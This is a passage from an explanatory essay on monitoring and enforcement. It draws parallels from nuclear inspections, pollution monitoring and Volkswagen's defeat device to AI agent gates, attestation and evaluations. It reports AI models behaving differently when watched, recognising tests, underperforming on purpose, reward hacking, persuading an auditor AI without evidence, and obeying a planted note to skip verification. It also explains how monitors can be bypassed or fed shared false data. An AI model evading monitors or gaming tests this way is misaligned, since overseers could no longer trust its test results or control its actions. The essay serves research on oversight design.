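2. The agent sends the gate a description of the email.
3. The gate compares the request with rules that the agent cannot edit, and with its own record of what the agent has done, such as whether it has opened customer files.
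4. If the gate approves, it sends the email itself and records that it did so.

An agent that skips this check cannot send the email, because it does not have the password. If the company moved the check to another machine but left the password with the agent, the agent could still skip the check. The gate also has to send the exact message it checked, or the agent could get one message approved and have another sent.

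Kaptein and colleagues call these two arrangements voluntary and enforced compliance, and argue that only enforced compliance gives guarantees that anyone can verify. Their example of a working system is made by Kyvvu, a company with which at least two of them are affiliated. Agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step and wait for its decision. By the authors' own standard, this is enforcement only if an agent cannot act without calling the engine.

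The outside gate can meet Anderson's first two requirements, but whether it is small enough to meet the third depends on what it has to decide. A program that looks up an address in a list of approved recipients can be short enough to verify. If the gate uses a language model to judge whether a spreadsheet contains customer data, it relies on a component that nobody knows how to test completely.

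### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor that works by watching. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the program has done and is about to do, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

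Schneider proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some identifiable bad event never happens. Let P be the set of runs that obey a rule. The rule is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ P ⟹ there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. In words, every violation appears within a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it.

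One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It starts in the state "no file read", in which it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to the state "file read", and from then on it stops the program at any attempt to send a message.

Other rules fail the test for different reasons:

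- *A customer who pays eventually gets the service.* However long the customer has waited, the service might still arrive, so no finite run shows a violation. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it can't make the seller deliver.
- *The program's output reveals nothing about a secret.* Whether this is true depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only one run.
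- *Nobody waits more than a minute for a file.* This is a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it, because stopping the program does not stop the clock.

A designer can sometimes substitute a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. Forbidding all messages after the program has read a secret file prevents those messages from leaking the file, but also blocks many harmless ones. At the extreme, a monitor that forbids everything enforces every safety property but makes the program useless.

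Schneider's result assumes that the monitor is protected from the program it watches, which he calls the target. For this, he says, the monitor must be able to stop the target. It must also receive a correct and complete account of the target's steps, for which he points to complete mediation. Finally, the target must not be able to write to the monitor's memory or change its rules, a condition he calls isolation.

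A rule about sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one. A complete account of these ways is hard to obtain, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

A check can be isolated from a program without running on a separate machine. Schneider describes tools that edit a program before it runs and insert checks whose memory only the inserted code can reach. If the editing tool works, the program can neither skip nor change these checks, even though they sit inside it. If an AI agent writes new code as it goes, every new piece would have to pass through the tool as well. The usual objection to checks inside an agent therefore applies only to checks that the agent can rewrite or avoid.

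### Irreversible actions and fallible judges

AI agents often take actions that nobody can undo, under rules that require judgement. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends Schneider's theory to such agents, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- Never email private information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day.
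- Send nothing after the user has withdrawn permission.

A gate can enforce the last two rules exactly. It needs a trustworthy clock, a running total for each recipient and a record of whether the user's permission still stands. Ray proves a general version of this for gates that decide before each action and receive correct answers to any factual questions. Such a gate can enforce a rule without blocking a compliant agent if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can track whether the agent has broken it.

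Irreversibility rules out some policies that a more flexible monitor could enforce. One such policy is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor that can hold actions back could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived, then release both. Ray's gate has to decide on the payment at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to comply.

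The rule about private information raises a different problem, because the gate relies on a judge that makes mistakes about what counts as private. Ray tested this by running an agent 949 times against attacks that tried to misdirect it. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate with a small language model as its judge cut this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and that improvement could be due to chance.

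Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. Some of those five may reflect ordinary variation between runs. Even so, recordings of an agent working without a gate don't reliably show how it would behave with one, so the owner has to test the agent and the gate together.

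### Adding a gate or rebuilding the agent

Kaptein and colleagues propose putting a gate between existing agents and their tools. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that this kind of addition leaves gaps, because one set of people decides what the agent can do and another decides what the monitor covers. In McCann's example, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent can also send that information out of the company through a web-browsing tool, which the filter does not check. Adding a filter for the browser closes that path, but the next tool added may open another.

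McCann instead proposes removing the agent's ability to act directly. The agent's code can only compute and output descriptions of proposed actions. A single component receives every description, checks it, and either carries out the action or refuses. No action can bypass the check, because only the component that checks can act.

McCann supports this design with a calculation. If a monitor covers 99% of the paths an agent can take, and the agent takes 100 actions that each have an independent 1% chance of falling outside, the probability that at least one escapes the monitor is

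1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

After 1,000 actions, the chance that at least one went unchecked is above 99.99%. This overstates the danger from a well-behaved agent, because most of its unchecked actions would be harmless. The calculation also assumes that each action's chance of going unchecked is independent of the others, which understates the danger from an agent that looks for gaps. Such an agent needs to find an uncovered path only once and can then use it every time.

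McCann also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour will comply with a given rule. This is a good reason not to rely on inspecting an agent's code in advance. It is a weaker objection to a gate that examines each action before it happens, because the gate does not have to predict anything. McCann's own design avoids the theorem in the same way, though the hardest judgements still need a fallible judge. The component can verify that the agent has permission to send email, for example, but not whether an attachment contains private information.

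The two positions are closer than they look. McCann writes that a monitor with the power to block actions is no longer a monitor but a "governance boundary", and the gate that Kaptein and colleagues want would qualify if it intercepted every action. They admit that they are assuming it would. McCann instead proposes a design in which actions have no other path, and Mashin, the company where McCann works, has published machine-checked proofs to support it. The proofs cover the design but do not show whether the rules are good. McCann acknowledges that the design cannot be added to an existing agent as an extra layer, and that most current agent software would need rebuilding.

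For a new system with dangerous powers, McCann's approach looks stronger because its designers start with no paths and add each one deliberately. Anyone who adds a gate to an existing agent has to find all the paths it already has. A company that can't rebuild its agents can still get some of the same protection by taking away their passwords and network connections and restoring access only through the gate. Neither paper reports a test against an agent that was trying to get out, so we don't know how large the difference is in practice.

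There is also a case for a separate observer, because when one component checks actions, carries them out and writes the record, a single bug can corrupt all three. McCann counts it as an advantage that the record cannot diverge from what the component did, but an outside record, such as the mail server's own log, could reveal an email that the component sent but did not record.

### How an outsider can tell that the check ran

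A company can inspect its own gate, but a person who uses another company's agent over the internet has only the developer's word that any check took place. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to give that person some evidence. Here the overseen party is the developer, who might skip or quietly weaken the check.

Their system relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that runs a program in isolation and can sign statements about it. It works as follows:

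1. The developer puts a publicly available guardrail inside a wrapper program, whose code is also public, and loads the wrapper into the protected area.
2. The protected area computes a fingerprint of the wrapper, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The developer loads the agent itself, which can stay secret. The wrapper passes messages to and from the agent and applies the guardrail to them.
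4. When a user asks a question, the wrapper computes a second fingerprint from the question and the answer.
5. The protected area signs a document that contains both fingerprints, using a key that the developer does not have.
6. The user checks the signature, compares the first fingerprint with one computed from the public code, and compares the second with the question and answer on the screen.

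If everything matches, the answer came from the stated wrapper, with the guardrail in place. Jin and colleagues simulated 210 attempts to cheat by changing the guardrail's code, the signed document or the answer. The user's checks exposed all of them.

With this protection, answers took 25% to 38% longer to generate, and the signature added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary server that could run the same agent. A business might well accept the delay and expense for an agent that gives financial advice, but perhaps not for one that recommends films.

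Even with this evidence, users have to trust the cloud provider, in this case Amazon, to compute the fingerprints correctly and protect the signing key. A flaw in the wrapper could let the agent get round the guardrail from inside the protected area, and because the agent is secret, users could not look for signs that it was built to do so. In the experiments, the guardrail's language model ran on an outside service, so the attestation could show that the wrapper was programmed to consult that service, but not what the service did with the request. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

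A valid attestation proves that the check ran, but the check can still judge wrongly. The content-safety guardrail in the experiments caught only 54% of unsafe material. Its code has to be public, so a malicious developer can study it and build an agent whose harmful answers get past it, each with a valid attestation. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

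### When the overseen party controls the site

Attestation works because the developer doesn't control the hardware that signs the statements. But some monitors have to operate on premises that the overseen party owns and guards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, puts seals and cameras in nuclear facilities, and a government can cut a seal or take down a camera whenever it likes, so the equipment can at best show that someone has tampered with it.

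Iran removed some of the agency's cameras in 2022. After a removal like this, inspectors know that monitoring has stopped and roughly when, and they keep what they had already learned. It is much harder for them to find out what happened while the camera was gone, since a reinstalled camera records only what happens from then on. How much this matters depends on what the camera covered. Inspectors who return to a uranium store can weigh the uranium again and compare the result with their last figure. If the camera covered a workshop, they may have no way to establish how many machine parts the workshop made in the meantime or where those parts went.

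A larger gap opened in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA has had no access to the main sites since. Further attacks followed from February 2026. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), a deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that Iran would not readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the agency had probably made its request to find out how well American weapons had worked.

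The agency still knows some things. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. In October, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that it had identified no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, presumably based on observation from a distance. The agency also estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further.

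But as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses, that figure is a historical record, not a current inventory. The agency cannot determine how much of the material remains, in what form or where. It knows even less about an enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The attacks prevented an inspection planned for the next day, and the agency still does not know the facility's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. With no earlier inspection for comparison, inspectors who visit later could not tell what had changed.

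Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency's November report, in which the agency says it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. Failing to verify that the material is still in peaceful use is not evidence that someone has diverted it. Iran says it has continued to meet its obligations and denies seeking a bomb.

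By Bayes' rule, a monitor that is off is weaker evidence of misbehaviour when innocent outages are more common. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 parties, there was a 92% chance that a party whose monitor was off had misbehaved, because innocent outages were rare. If a war also disabled the monitors of half the 900 well-behaved parties, 550 monitors would be off, only 100 of them because of misbehaviour, and the chance would fall to about 18%. The owner of a monitor therefore has good reason to make it reliable as well as hard to stop unnoticed.

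Noticing an outage does not restore monitoring either. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations, and two months later the inspectors were still shut out. A company that runs an AI agent can set the agent to stop whenever its monitor goes down, but nuclear inspectors have no comparable power over a state.

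## When the monitor looks, and what happens if the timing is known

A party that cannot influence its monitor may still be able to escape detection by behaving well whenever the monitor is checking. Few monitors check all the time. Tax inspectors, food inspectors and air-quality stations check only occasionally because each check costs money, and the party they oversee may know or guess when the next one will come.

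### The inspection game

Economists study this problem with a model called the inspection game. Each day a party decides whether to break a rule, and an inspector decides whether to check. An undetected violation gains the party 2, a detected one costs it 10, and obeying pays 0. If the inspector checks at random with probability p, and a check always detects a violation, then violating pays on average

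2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p

This is zero when p is one in six. If an inspector checks at random slightly more often than that, obeying is the better choice every day.

Now suppose the inspector checks one day in six but publishes the dates. The party obeys on that day, violates on the other five, and gains 10 in every six-day cycle. The inspector does almost as much work as before but deters almost nothing. With published dates, only daily checks would deter the party completely, so in this example keeping the dates secret has the same effect as inspecting six times as often.

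Secrecy can also be partial. Suppose the party gets advance warning of some share t of the checks, perhaps from a friend in the inspector's office, and violates only on days without a warning. Its average daily payoff is 2(1 − p) − 10p(1 − t), so p must exceed 1/(6 − 5t) to deter it.

| Share of checks the party learns of in advance | Share of days the inspector must check |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
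| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% |
| All | 100% |

A party can sometimes predict when it won't be checked even if nobody leaks the schedule. Suppose an inspector picks one day at random in each block of six. Once the check has happened, the party knows that it is safe until the block ends. On average 2.5 days remain, so the party still gains 5 per block, half of what it would gain from a published calendar. To avoid this, the inspector has to decide independently at random each day whether to check, and accept that some weeks will have several checks and others none.

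The inspector should keep the dates secret but publish how often checks happen, because a party that underestimates the rate may violate anyway. The inspector also has to keep to that rate when checks find nothing. If the party always obeys, each check looks like a waste of money, and a manager may be tempted to cut the budget. If checks then become less frequent and the party notices, it has reason to start violating.

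### Air quality on unmonitored days

The United States has in effect run the published-calendar version of this game for decades in its air pollution monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether counties meet national limits on particulate matter, the tiny particles in polluted air. A county that fails faces tighter restrictions on its factories and can lose federal highway money. Many of the monitoring stations operate only one day in six, and the EPA posts the next year's dates on its website.

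Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, investigated whether the air is dirtier on the other five days. The stations record nothing on those days, so Zou used readings from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates the amount of particles in the air from their effect on sunlight. The data covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013.

Pollution was roughly level across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored one. It was 1.6% higher on an average unmonitored day than on a monitored day, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when it had been far below the limit.

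Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so few other explanations are plausible, but Zou tested several:

- Near stations that operate every day, the air was no cleaner on the dates in the six-day calendar.
- Stations that measure certain hazardous pollutants mostly follow the same calendar, but those pollutants have no legal limit. Zou found no gap there either, so it does not come from the act of measuring.
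- At 490 sites where the EPA retired a six-day monitor, the gap had been about 2.1%. It closed after the monitor was gone.

After monitoring sites were retired, pollution there rose on what had been the monitored days and hardly changed on other days. Local people had apparently been reducing pollution on monitored days without moving it to other days.

It is less clear who was responsible. The gap closely followed the previous month's readings, which factories rarely have, so Zou doubts that they coordinated this themselves. Local governments do have those readings. They also issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings. This suggests some coordination by officials, but it can explain only part of the gap and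 does not prove what any official intended.

A gap of 1.6% is much smaller than the inspection game would predict, perhaps because a county's pollution comes from thousands of sources that no one controls. The satellite also measures the whole column of air above a site, while the stations measure air at ground level. Such a gap would not change whether most counties met the limit. It matters most for counties close to the limit, which also had the strongest reason to create one.

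Officials who run a monitor can also shut it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether air-quality monitors tended to shut down when local governments forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

### The Volkswagen case

The counties needed a calendar to know when to behave well, but Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that could detect an emissions test and reduce emissions while it lasted. Regulators call this software a defeat device. Random dates and more frequent tests are useless against it, since it responds to the test itself.

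The discovery began with a plan to test diesel cars sold in the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides were stricter than in Europe. According to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to use the results to persuade European legislators that low emissions were feasible.

ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* explains that the university's researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, and tested two on rollers in the state regulator's laboratory.

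One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW X5, averaged at or below the standard, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*, which made it harder to blame the equipment or the roads for the Volkswagens' results. The project's award was only about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the work.

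The researchers submitted their report in May 2014. Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* recounts that Volkswagen disputed the findings and carried out a voluntary recall that did not fix the problem. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the defeat device only in September 2015, after regulators had run more tests. According to the ICCT, half a million cars in the United States were affected.

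The road measurements worked because the software did not recognise them as a test. A manufacturer that expected them could try to program its software to recognise them too, so an inspector who relies on a test being unfamiliar may have to keep changing it.

### The absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) cites the diesel scandal as a real example of the absent supervisor problem, in which an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. In the paper's test for this problem, an agent moves across a small grid towards a goal, and the shortest path crosses a yellow tile that the designers want it to avoid. A supervisor is present in a random half of the runs, and the agent can see whether one is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile when the supervisor is present, and none when the supervisor is absent.

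*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, reports that the long path earns 41 points, while the short path earns 47 without the supervisor and 17 with it. An agent that could not see the supervisor would expect 32 points from the short path, so it would do better to take the long one. Any chance of supervision above 20% would deter it from taking the short path. As in the inspection game, the agent breaks the rule because it knows when it can do so safely.

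Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of learning agent, and both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. They had expected this, because the agents were maximising their points and lost none for crossing the tile in unsupervised runs, even though it was still off limits. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, but not how often more capable systems will develop it.

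Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the test with four language models, without explaining the rules. All four preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was present, so they broke the rule but showed no sign of exploiting the supervisor's absence. Modern language models do react to being watched in some other experiments. In those, the models usually have to work out for themselves whether they are in a test.

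### AI models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. In an early systematic study in 2025, nine leading models had to identify which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also tended to mistake real use for tests.

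*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison of 12 models, with scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families tested. These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, not whether it considers the question unprompted or would act on the answer.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the tests it was given in 2025 and would then "generally behave unusually well". According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, and misbehaviour increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test simply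 reminds the model of its principles, but could not rule out that recognising tests accounted for some of its good results.

In another experiment, researchers gave ten models a rule to follow and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports that the models followed the rule more often when told they might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Following the rule meant setting aside values such as sympathy in everyday dilemmas, so breaking it was not always a sign of bad character.

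Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings while they worked. All six respected them less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. The models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models are a small sample.

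### What a passed test is worth

If a dangerous model can recognise a test and behave well during it, a pass is weaker evidence of safety, just as a lack of alarms is if the model can silence its monitor.

More tests help less when the same giveaways let a model recognise all of them. With the figures from the earlier Bayesian illustration, if a dangerous model has an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, ten passes reduce the estimated chance of danger from 10% to below 0.1%. But if half of all dangerous models recognise every test, no number of passes reduces it below 5.3%. Tests that one team builds with the same tools probably share giveaways, so many passes may be little more evidence of safety than one.

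A failed test also becomes harder to interpret, because a model that misjudges the test's purpose can fail it and then behave properly in real use. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A developer could then mistake a capable model for a weak one.

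A test can still be valid when something gives it away. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a task seems artificial but real users also set it, the model will be just as suspicious in real use, so the test is still a fair guide. Signs that appear only in the test environment, such as a fake website, undermine the test more.

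### Remedies and their costs

Random timing is usually the easiest remedy. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for AI agents, so that an agent always has reason to behave as if someone were watching. The burden is mostly administrative, since staff have to be available at short notice and nobody can leak the dates. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid this burden. But random timing works only if the overseen party cannot recognise a check, so it does not work for cars with defeat devices or for models that can spot a test.

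Continuous monitoring leaves no safe time to misbehave, so it doesn't matter whether the overseen party knows it is being watched. Zou cites EPA figures of roughly $21,000 a year to run a station one day in six and $41,000 to run it daily. Daily monitoring at all of the roughly 600 six-day sites would add about $12 million a year to a network that costs $48 million. Monitoring one day in three may achieve much of the benefit for less money. At stations on that schedule, the average gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found a response at some stations far from any daily monitor.

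For AI agents, continuous monitoring means recording and scanning everything they do in real use. Much of the effort then goes into reviewing the results. At Anthropic, people read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that the monitors flag, and if an agent could predict which ones, it would have the same advantage as if it knew when a monitor would look. Monitoring in real use also finds a dangerous model only after it has had a chance to do harm, so developers still need tests before release.

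A third option is to make tests look like ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. It takes real conversations with an earlier model and removes details that could identify the user.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
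4. Another model checks the replies for misbehaviour, and the share that misbehave becomes the forecast for real use.
5. After release, OpenAI repeats the check on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

The new models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially between models, the simulations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older set of difficult prompts. But the simulations underestimated the rate of one form of cheating by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues blame most of the largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real environment, which are hard to avoid when a model uses outside tools.

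Realistic tests also raise privacy concerns, because they require real conversations. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts are less informative about those uses. Outsiders can run a version with public collections of conversations, but its predictions are weaker. According to Infobae, OpenAI also warns that a test setting that convinces one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

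Ordinary conversations also contain few opportunities for the rarest and most serious kinds of harm, so Williams and colleagues still see a need for traditional stress tests. Testers usually have to invent such opportunities, and models recognise invented situations most easily. Evaluators can partly compensate by examining a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test, or by suppressing those signs, as Anthropic did. Outside evaluators often lack the access this requires, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that developers should give it to them.

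## What the monitor is shown and how it judges

A monitor that checks at unpredictable times can still be misled, because the party it oversees often supplies the evidence. Even with sound evidence, the monitor may judge wrongly, and a second monitor may make the same mistake.

### Air pollution figures in China

American counties could influence the air on the days when a station measured it, but Chinese cities also controlled the measurements. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of third-party air monitoring in China, national environmental targets have counted towards city leaders' evaluations since 2005, and city governments controlled the collection of air-quality data until 2016. Officials whose evaluations would suffer from bad readings were therefore in charge of the measurements.

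As part of its declared war on air pollution, the central government automated the monitoring, on different days in different cities. This gave officials less opportunity to change a figure between the instrument and the report. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% as soon as monitoring became automatic and stayed up. If the air itself was no dirtier, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35/135).

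To rule out a real rise in pollution, Greenstone and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump at a cut-off date. They made 654 such comparisons. Weather, traffic and industry all affect the air, but they would not be expected to change abruptly on the day a city automates its monitoring, and are even less likely to do so in city after city on different dates. A gradual national trend would appear as a slope, and the effect of a cold spell would be temporary.

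The jump is strong evidence that the measurement changed, but it doesn't prove that falsification by officials explains the whole increase. A new instrument can give higher readings than an old one for technical reasons, and Greenstone and colleagues call the earlier information biased and imperfect. Online searches for face masks and air filters, which strongly predict purchases, increased after automation, so in either case residents had probably been buying too little protection.

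Automation protects a reading once the instrument has taken it, but it can't ensure that the air around the instrument is typical of the city. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* mentions concerns that local governments sprayed water near the stations to improve the figures. The instrument's readings would then be accurate, but only for unusually clean air. The central government handed data collection to third-party operators in 2016, but they still measure air that the city can influence. An outside source, such as the satellite Zou used in the United States, is a useful check because a city can't clean only the air that the satellite measures.

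### Two checks that use the same data

An agent's monitor has the same weakness if it relies on the data the agent used. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulated electricity network with many solar panels. When the panels export power, they raise the voltage on nearby lines, so the operator caps their exports to keep the voltage within 5% of its standard value. An AI agent proposes relaxing some of the caps. A gate outside the agent then uses a computer model of the network to predict the voltage, and blocks the change if the prediction is too high.

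The agent cannot skip or alter this gate, but both rely on the same estimate of the network's current state, which comes partly from reports that the solar equipment sends through its vendors' internet services. If someone falsifies those reports, the agent and the gate both calculate from the same false data, and the gate's approval shows only that their results agree.

Xia tested several gates on requests that would have taken the voltage slightly over the limit or left it slightly under. Without an attack, the ordinary gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests used in the attack test. The table shows the results when an attacker falsified the solar equipment's reports, and how often each gate wrongly rejected requests without an attack.

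| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data only | 95% | 3% |
| Shared data with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Shared data with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the same equipment a second time | 94% | 3% |
| Compares the estimate with separate meters | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates safety from separate meters | 3% | 21% |

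Asking again was almost useless because the attacker repeated the false values. Adding more checkers that read those values would fail for the same reason. Stricter margins helped only when they also blocked most legitimate requests.

Xia's best gate gets its evidence from customers' electricity meters, which report through a channel the attacker does not control:

1. It chooses four metering points where the request should raise the voltage most.
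2. It reads the voltage at those points.
3. It adds the predicted rise to each reading, and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit.
4. If the request passes, the gate can first apply a quarter or half of the change and check that the voltage responds as predicted.

The gate recalculates the result from the meter readings because just comparing them with the estimate could miss an attack. Suppose the limit is 105% of the standard voltage, the real voltage is 103.8%, and the request would add 1.4 points, bringing the voltage to an unsafe 105.2%. If an attacker lowers the estimate to 103.4%, the predicted result is 104.8%, and a check based on the estimate would approve the request. A meter reading of 103.8% differs from the false estimate by only 0.4 points, and since these meters are typically off by about 0.3%, the difference might look like ordinary error. Adding the 1.4 points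 to the meter reading gives 105.2%, so the gate rejects the request.

The meters were also less useful when Xia fed their readings into the shared estimate, where the false reports outweighed them. With both methods tuned to the same rate of false rejections, this version approved 32% of unsafe requests under attack, compared with 8% for the gate that recalculated. Separate evidence has to be able to overrule the suspect evidence, because averaging the two leaves much of the error in place.

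The gate was less independent than Xia had expected. Its predicted rise still depended partly on what the solar equipment reported, and an attacker who targeted that input got 87% of unsafe requests approved. Xia closed this route by calculating the rise from the caps the operator had set. Attacks designed for the repaired gate still succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 78% for attacks designed for the version that used meter readings in its estimate. A designer therefore has to trace the origin of everything the gate uses, including its own model.

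Whether evidence is independent also depends on what has gone wrong. The meters protect well against false reports from solar equipment, but the gate's reading of them depends on the company's records of which wire each meter is on. An error in those records causes mistakes in both the model and the meter check. The repaired design is weaker in such cases. In Xia's tests, the full gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary gate.

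Xia also put three Claude models in the agent's role and gave them access to the meters. They usually checked the estimate against the meters without being told to, and none approved an unsafe request in full under the basic attacks. But when the data included a note saying that verification was unnecessary, two of the models approved three unsafe requests between them. The enforced gate blocked all three. In another test, Xia offered two of the models the gate as an optional tool, and they used it in 93% and 100% of runs. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate itself had missed nearly all of the remaining ones. Compulsion may matter more for an agent that wants to avoid the check, but these agents showed no sign of wanting to.

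These results come from a simulation of one network, with attacks and tools that Xia designed. The requests were deliberately close to the limit, so the rate of false rejections would be much lower than 21% in ordinary use.

### When the overseen system explains itself

The overseen party may also influence how a monitor interprets evidence that is genuine and complete. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post, reports an experiment in which one AI system audited the decisions of another, called the actor. The 150 cases concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and developers' disclosures about their models. In every case the actor had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy, so the auditor should have objected.

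The actor first submitted its decision and evidence, and the auditor recorded an initial verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor could then reply before the auditor gave a final verdict. In one case, the auditor noticed that a model had met its overall target but performed poorly for some small-business customers. The actor admitted the gap but argued that the company could disclose it and deal with it through later testing. Accepting this argument would mean accepting a promise in place of the missing evidence.

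In 12% of cases, the auditor objected at first, but the actor persuaded it to approve the decision, sometimes with caveats, without giving it new evidence. The auditor made no wrong approvals in the 25 cases where the actor could not reply. Instructing the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish as evidence reduced the rate to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned model disclosures, especially where the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and aim its reply at the exact question left open.

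This is a single blog study with a small comparison group. If the auditor wrongly approved 12% of cases even without a reply, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no wrong approvals in 25 cases. Because the auditor should have objected in every case, the experiment can't measure how often an explanation would correct an unfair objection. A rule against listening to explanations would prevent those corrections as well as the bad persuasion.

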